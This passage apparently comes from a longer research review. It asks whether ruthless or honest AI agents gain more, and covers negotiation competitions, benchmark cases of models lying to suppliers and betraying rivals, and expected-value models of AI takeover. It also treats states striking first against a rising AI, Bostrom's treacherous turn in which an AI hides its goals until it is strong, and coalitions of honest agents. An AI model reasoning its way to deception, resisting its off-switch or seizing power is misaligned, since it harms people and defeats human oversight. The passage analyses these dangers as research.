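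Tennant and colleagues then combined the two approaches in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024). They mixed selfish agents with several kinds of moral and antisocial ones, and let them choose partners before each dilemma. Some kinds of moral agent steered the selfish ones towards cooperation. The result partly supports both faul_sname and Gillen. Agents that defect come under pressure when others can avoid them, but a selfish agent can respond by changing its behaviour while keeping its motives.

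A learned habit of cooperating may also be less fragile than it sounds. The agent has learned that cooperation usually brings more reward than betrayal, and it doesn't recalculate this at every move, so it will go on cooperating for a while even if betrayal starts to bring more. A language model that works out each decision afresh could notice the change at once and stop cooperating.

Researchers can train language models in the same way. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues rewarded a small language model for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma morally. A model that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn this, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. In a real negotiation, those strategies would have to carry over much further, from games with two labelled moves to situations where nobody has said what counts as defecting.

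### Warm and dominant negotiators

In most deals, both sides gain from an agreement but each wants a larger share. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times.

Warm agents, which were friendly and tried to build a relationship, did better on all the main measures. They expressed more gratitude and asked more questions, and agents that did so reached more deals. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves. But dominance was associated with longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

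Whether a dominant agent earns more than a warm one depends on both its share of each deal and how often it reaches one. In an invented example, two agents can divide $100 if they agree. A dominant agent that gets $70 from each deal but reaches one only half the time averages $35. A warm agent that gets $50 and reaches a deal 80 per cent of the time averages $40. If the dominant agent's partners had no alternative and accepted 60 per cent of the time, it would average $42, more than the warm agent.

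However, an unscrupulous maximiser can also be warm, thanking its partner and asking questions whenever this helps. A charming but ruthless employee might likewise have avoided the penalties that disagreeable people incurred at work. Some competitors also told their agents to hide information or tried to manipulate the other side's model with planted instructions. The competition shows that a hostile manner can lose deals, but it provides much less evidence about whether a friendly agent gains by being honest.

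### Where ruthlessness paid

Lies worked best on those who could not check them or respond. A simulated supplier that matched a false quote lost money without finding out why, and a customer who was refused a refund had no obvious way to retaliate. Rivals in the Arena could at least respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Against them, the more ruthless models lost much of the advantage they had when working alone.

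Betrayal was also an advantage when one agent's gain could end the game. In Diplomacy, once o3 had eliminated Opus, it no longer needed Opus's trust. But in the Arena, even an agent that had just captured every customer faced the same rivals the next morning.

Partner choice had the clearest effect in the experiments with simple learning agents. Each agent could see how others had behaved and refuse to play with them, which pushed even selfish agents towards cooperation. Vending-Bench doesn't test this well, since agents share one site and get new names in every game. A useful next experiment would let agents keep their names, see each other's records from earlier games and choose which rivals to share a site with. If rivals still agreed to another truce with Opus 5, its record would not be much of a handicap.

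## When can a ruthless agent do without partners?

Losing partners doesn't hurt an agent that is strong enough to take by force what it would otherwise have to trade for. An agent that isn't yet sure of its strength has to choose between keeping the benefits of cooperation and trying to take everything. A successful attempt would be a betrayal with a permanent gain, which is more tempting to a more patient agent.

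### A secure share or an attempt at everything

Suppose an agent can either cooperate and keep a secure share s of everything at stake, or try to seize all of it, which works with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing. If the agent values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much to it, cooperating is worth s and the attempt is worth p on average. The agent therefore makes the attempt when p is greater than s.

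Now suppose value grows with the square root of resources, so that the agent needs four times as much to be twice as well off. The whole is still worth 1, but the share is worth √s. This agent makes the attempt only when p is greater than √s.

| Secure share | Linear agent attempts above | Square-root agent attempts above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
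| One in a million | One in a million | 0.1% |

Both agents have unbounded goals, so both will gamble at poor odds if their share is small enough. An agent's share can also shrink when it loses nothing. Suppose that an agent owns 1 per cent of an economy, and new technology then multiplies the economy's total resources by 10,000, with all the gains going to others. The agent now owns only one millionth of the total. If it is a linear agent, it would have needed a 1 per cent chance of success to justify an attack before the change, and now needs only a one in a million chance. An agent that already had enough would have no more reason to attack than before.

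An agent with an unbounded goal is a worse partner even if it never lies. It could tell its partners openly that it will cooperate as long as its chance of seizing everything stays below 1 per cent. To keep the chance that low, they would have to watch the agent and keep forces ready indefinitely, which would use up some of what they gain from dealing with it. They wouldn't need to guard against an agent if they could be sure it had a side constraint against seizing power.

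Partners could offer the agent a larger share of resources, but those resources would also help it fight. If raising its share from 1 to 5 per cent also raised its chance of a successful takeover from 0.5 to 6 per cent, an agent that values resources linearly would switch from cooperating to attacking.

### Paying a cautious agent

Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether an AI attacks people depends on how much it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. Shulman suggested that if nobody can build reliably safe AIs, it would still help to build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy.

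Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) turns this idea into a proposal for AI companies. Forethought, a research organisation, wants them to train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, so steeply that the total value has a ceiling. In its main example, w dollars are worth

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Unlimited wealth is then worth 1, and $394 is worth just over 0.98. Suppose the AI gives a takeover a 50 per cent chance of success and thinks people are only 51 per cent likely to pay what they promise. An offer of $394 is still enough, because 0.51 times its value is just over 0.5. Spread over time, this is a wage of about 10 cents a day. Given the same probabilities, a linear AI would demand more than 98 per cent of everything, and a square-root AI more than 96 per cent.

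An AI with such a ceiling mainly compares its chance of being paid with its chance of winning. If it thought people were only 49 per cent likely to pay, no offer would be large enough. The proposal therefore relies on people having a reputation for keeping their word to AIs, and Forethought accepts that it won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to win. Too much caution is also a problem, because an AI more cautious than the one in the example would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

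Companies can train AIs on small gambles but not on real opportunities to seize power, so caution learned from the gambles has to carry over to those opportunities. Current models become more cautious as the stakes rise, at least in hypothetical choices. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that, to avoid risk, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5 per cent of a gamble's average value at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 per cent at $10 million. That is still much closer to the behaviour of an agent whose utility is linear in money, which would give up nothing, than to that of an agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth. With no other wealth, the square-root agent would give up half the average value, accepting $5 million in place of an even chance of $20 million.

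### Why others may act first

Partners who foresee an attempt to do without them can act first. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this danger with a standard model from political science, in which two sides can either agree on how to divide some resources or fight over them, destroying part of them. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 per cent of the original total from fighting. Both therefore do better under any division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent. But they may still fight if one side is growing stronger, because that side will later have reason to demand more than it agreed to.

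Suppose that an AI and a group of states divide resources worth 1 in each of two periods. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war now and an 80 per cent chance in the second period. A war permanently destroys 20 per cent of the resources, and whoever wins it keeps the rest from then on. Over both periods, the two sides can expect:

| | States | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.44 | 0.16 |
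| Peace now, then the AI uses its strength | At most 1.36 | At least 0.64 |
| Peace, and the AI takes only 0.2 in each period | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Both sides prefer the last arrangement to war. But in the second period the AI could expect 0.64 from fighting, so if it is a maximiser, the states can't trust its promise to accept 0.2. They do better to attack at once, even if the AI offers them everything in the first period. The maximiser therefore gets only 0.16, even though it has not yet betrayed anyone. An AI that the states could trust to keep the promise would get 0.4.

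States have acted on this reasoning. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Goldstein argues that an AI's off-switch is a similar case, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute.

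Partners can also restrain an agent without a war, for example by refusing to sell it computing power. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities. But an agent that expects to be restrained has a reason to strike first, or to hide its goals until nobody can restrain it.

### Cooperation that lasts while the agent is weak

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical AI that researchers test in a closed environment. The smarter it gets, the better it behaves, so they release it. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to reshape the world to suit its goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

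An AI can turn on its partners without ever having pretended to like them. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains that an agent gets more through trade until it is capable enough to get more by force. But an agent that expects to grow stronger may keep cooperating well after its chance of succeeding by force exceeds its share from cooperation. If its share is 10 per cent and its chance of success is 20 per cent now but will be 60 per cent next year, a patient agent will wait. Its partners therefore can't infer from its cooperation that it would expect to get less by using force now.

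Cautious agents have even more reason to wait. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that cautious AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would lose the warning that an early, failed rebellion would give. Forethought replied that an AI that accepted payment for revealing its real goals would give the same warning without the damage.

Sobel's hidden enemy also waits, but its victim can stop dealing with it after the betrayal. Bostrom's AI waits until being cut off would no longer matter to it. It might even accept being shut down if it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals. Bostrom suggests it could malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers, so they put more trust in the next system.

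In another of Bostrom's examples, the AI wants to make its sponsor happy and hides nothing at first. For a long time it can make the sponsor happy only by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. A partner who had inspected its motives beforehand would have found a sincere wish to make the sponsor happy. Partners therefore need to know both an agent's motives and what it would do with abilities it doesn't yet have.

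Danaher (2015) compares Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism, the view that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, who may have reasons beyond human understanding. Similarly, if a dangerous AI would behave well while it was weak, good behaviour is no evidence that an AI is safe. This makes the danger hard to rule out, but researchers can still study what an AI does when it believes it could succeed, although a clever one may recognise the test. The treacherous turn also requires an AI to understand that it should wait until it is strong enough to win. If there were many dangerous AIs of different abilities, some would probably misjudge their chances and strike too early.

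### Do values that favour power win in the long run?

If no agent can ever defeat all the others, ruthless agents might still gradually gain on the rest, as fitter preferences do in evolutionary models. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether this would happen even if people could make AIs pursue any values they liked.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off, because all sides have a reason to agree to stop. Values that give their holders an advantage would be harder to deal with, since the winners would have no reason to stop.

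There is a general argument that an agent's values give it no such advantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers the assumption that whatever an AI with alien goals could do to gain long-run influence, humans with similar resources could do something equivalent. "Stealing" a strategy here means copying it. For example, a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips can gather resources in the same way, then put them to better use. If the assumption holds, agents with different values should roughly keep the shares of influence they start with.

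Christiano proposed it as an assumption to use in other arguments, not as a law, and it has several important exceptions:

- An agent with a side constraint against lying or killing can't copy a strategy that requires either.
- An agent that cares about living people has to protect them, which a paperclip maximiser needn't do.
- A threat to destroy everything gives more power to an agent that would mind the destruction less.
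- An agent that stops to reflect on its values may lose a race to one that doesn't.
- Nobody can copy a surprise attack that has already disabled them.

In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai added that people make mistakes about what they want. An AI that defers to its owner's mistakes may therefore lose to one that pursues its own goal.

The exception for side constraints puts rule-keepers at a disadvantage, but a maximiser can't copy everything either. A rule-keeper may get a deal because others believe it would keep its word even at a loss, as the trustworthy AI did in the two-period example. A maximiser can keep its word today, but that doesn't give others the same reason to trust it. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested that the exceptions might favour either side. Carlsmith agreed that it was a little unfair to pick, from all possible values, whichever ones would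 beat the good ones.

Carlsmith worries most about the values of what he calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser that reaches a new galaxy wants to save the galaxy's matter for paperclips, whereas locusts would burn all of it to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. If locusts gained 1 per cent on an initially equal rival in each round of expansion, they would have twice as much as the rival after 70 rounds and about 21,000 times as much after 1,000.

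The paperclip maximiser would accept an agreement to expand more slowly and waste less, but the locusts would not, because they only want to expand fast. The locusts might still win, even though they are about as bad at cooperation as an agent can be.

The locusts' advantage may not keep growing, however. If everyone soon expands at nearly the same top speed, and settled galaxies are easy to defend, they can't take what others already hold. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value.

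Carlsmith is less confident about defence, and concludes that the best futures would require strict limits on this kind of competition. People might forbid anyone to create locusts, or stop the locusts while they were still weak. But an authority able to do this everywhere could become a tyranny or prevent all further change, which Carlsmith also finds frightening.

### Can honest agents hold together?

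Richard Ngo's *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of competition between AIs. Ngo argues that a consequentialist AI, which judges actions by their outcomes, has a reason to acquire power. This brings it into conflict with people who don't share its values, people who disagree with it about how to promote them, and people who doubt that it will stick to them once it has power. Ngo would rather give AIs virtues such as honesty and integrity. Honest agents can trust each other instead of fighting among themselves, and can give each other reasons to stay honest. They are also less likely than consequentialists to talk themselves into a white lie.

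A commenter replied that competition between AIs will ultimately decide what happens, and that an AI committed to fair play is "not well-positioned to win against a consequentialist AI" that will do whatever it takes. The argument is strong if one considers only the actions available to each side, because a ruthless agent can be honest whenever honesty is useful, and can also lie, break agreements and strike first.

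But much depends on whether the ruthless agent has to face the others together. Suppose it has 20 per cent of all military power and eight honest agents have 10 per cent each. Suppose also that the odds in a fight equal the ratio of the squares of the two sides' strengths, and that the winner takes over the loser's forces. An agent twice as strong as its opponent then has a four-in-five chance of winning.

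| Situation | Ruthless agent's chance of taking everything |
|---|---|
| It attacks the others one at a time, and none helps another | 60% |
| All eight fight together | 6% |
| All eight fight together, but surprise triples its strength | 36% |

If its secure share is also 20 per cent, a linear maximiser will attack divided opponents, but it will attack united ones only if surprise gives it a large enough advantage. A square-root maximiser needs a chance of winning of more than 45 per cent, so it will attack only if its opponents are divided. Unity stops helping once one agent is stronger than all the others together. With 60 per cent of the power, that agent would have a 69 per cent chance of beating their combined force.

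Ngo's argument therefore holds only if honest agents defend each other and nobody is strong enough to defeat them all. Honesty would help them defend each other, because an agent that joins the defence must be able to rely on the others to join too. Eight maximisers could form the same alliance, but any of them would leave it if the attacker offered a better deal. Honest agents can also arm themselves, refuse to trade with an aggressor and fight back without breaking their promises. The commenter's argument is strongest if the honest agents are isolated, if striking first gives a great advantage, or if one AI is already far ahead.

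*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay Ammann wrote with Claude Opus 4.5, makes the most detailed case for coalitions. Ammann expects AI to improve fairly gradually, with no single actor dominating for at least several years. In that time, a coalition of people and AIs could use its gains from cooperation to strengthen its defences and build better ways of checking that members keep their agreements. This would make the coalition harder to attack and more attractive to join. Honesty and respect for others would survive because they help the coalition work.

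Ammann also gives reasons why an AI more powerful than any individual human might join. It would gain from trade, and even a successful attack would use up resources. It could find plenty of uncontested resources elsewhere in the universe. And if it wanted to build a more powerful successor, it would face the problem people face now of making sure the successor shared its goals.

These reasons would carry less weight with an agent that had an unbounded goal. It would want the coalition's resources as well as those elsewhere, and after expanding elsewhere it might be strong enough to come back and take the coalition's. Ammann accepts that the plan needs AIs with some goodwill towards others and a world in which defence is easier than attack. If attack is easier, there may be little anyone can do.

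A coalition must also decide whom to admit. Ngo concedes that virtues leave an AI more room for judgement than strict rules do, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. The coalition's members would have the same difficulty judging a newcomer.
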